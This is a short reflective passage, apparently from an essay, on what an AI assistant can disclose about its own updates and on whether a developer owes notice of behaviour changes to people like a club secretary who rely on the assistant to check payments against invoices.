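A system can disclose only what it has evidence for. After an update, it may have no record of how the earlier version behaved, so it can't notice the difference. It also doesn't decide when its developer will retrain it. If a user asks whether it will give the same advice next month, it should say that it doesn't know and that the developer may. The developer therefore has to supply the facts about a planned change, just as the doctor has to tell the treasurer that her drug can cause an urge to gamble, because she can't trace the urge to the drug herself.

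People outside the conversation also depend on this. Suppose the club secretary uses an assistant to compare every payment with its invoice before he adds the second signature. An update makes the assistant query fewer payments because most users found the queries annoying. On Lange's account, the developer owes the secretary notice of this change, but it owes such duties only to users, and the club's members are neither users nor Claude's principals. The members depend on the secretary, who knows that the queries safeguard £30,000 and can go back to checking the invoices himself.

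He may not get the notice, though, and the assistant may not be able to tell him that anything has changed. So he would do well to slip a false invoice into the pile every month and see whether the assistant still queries it.
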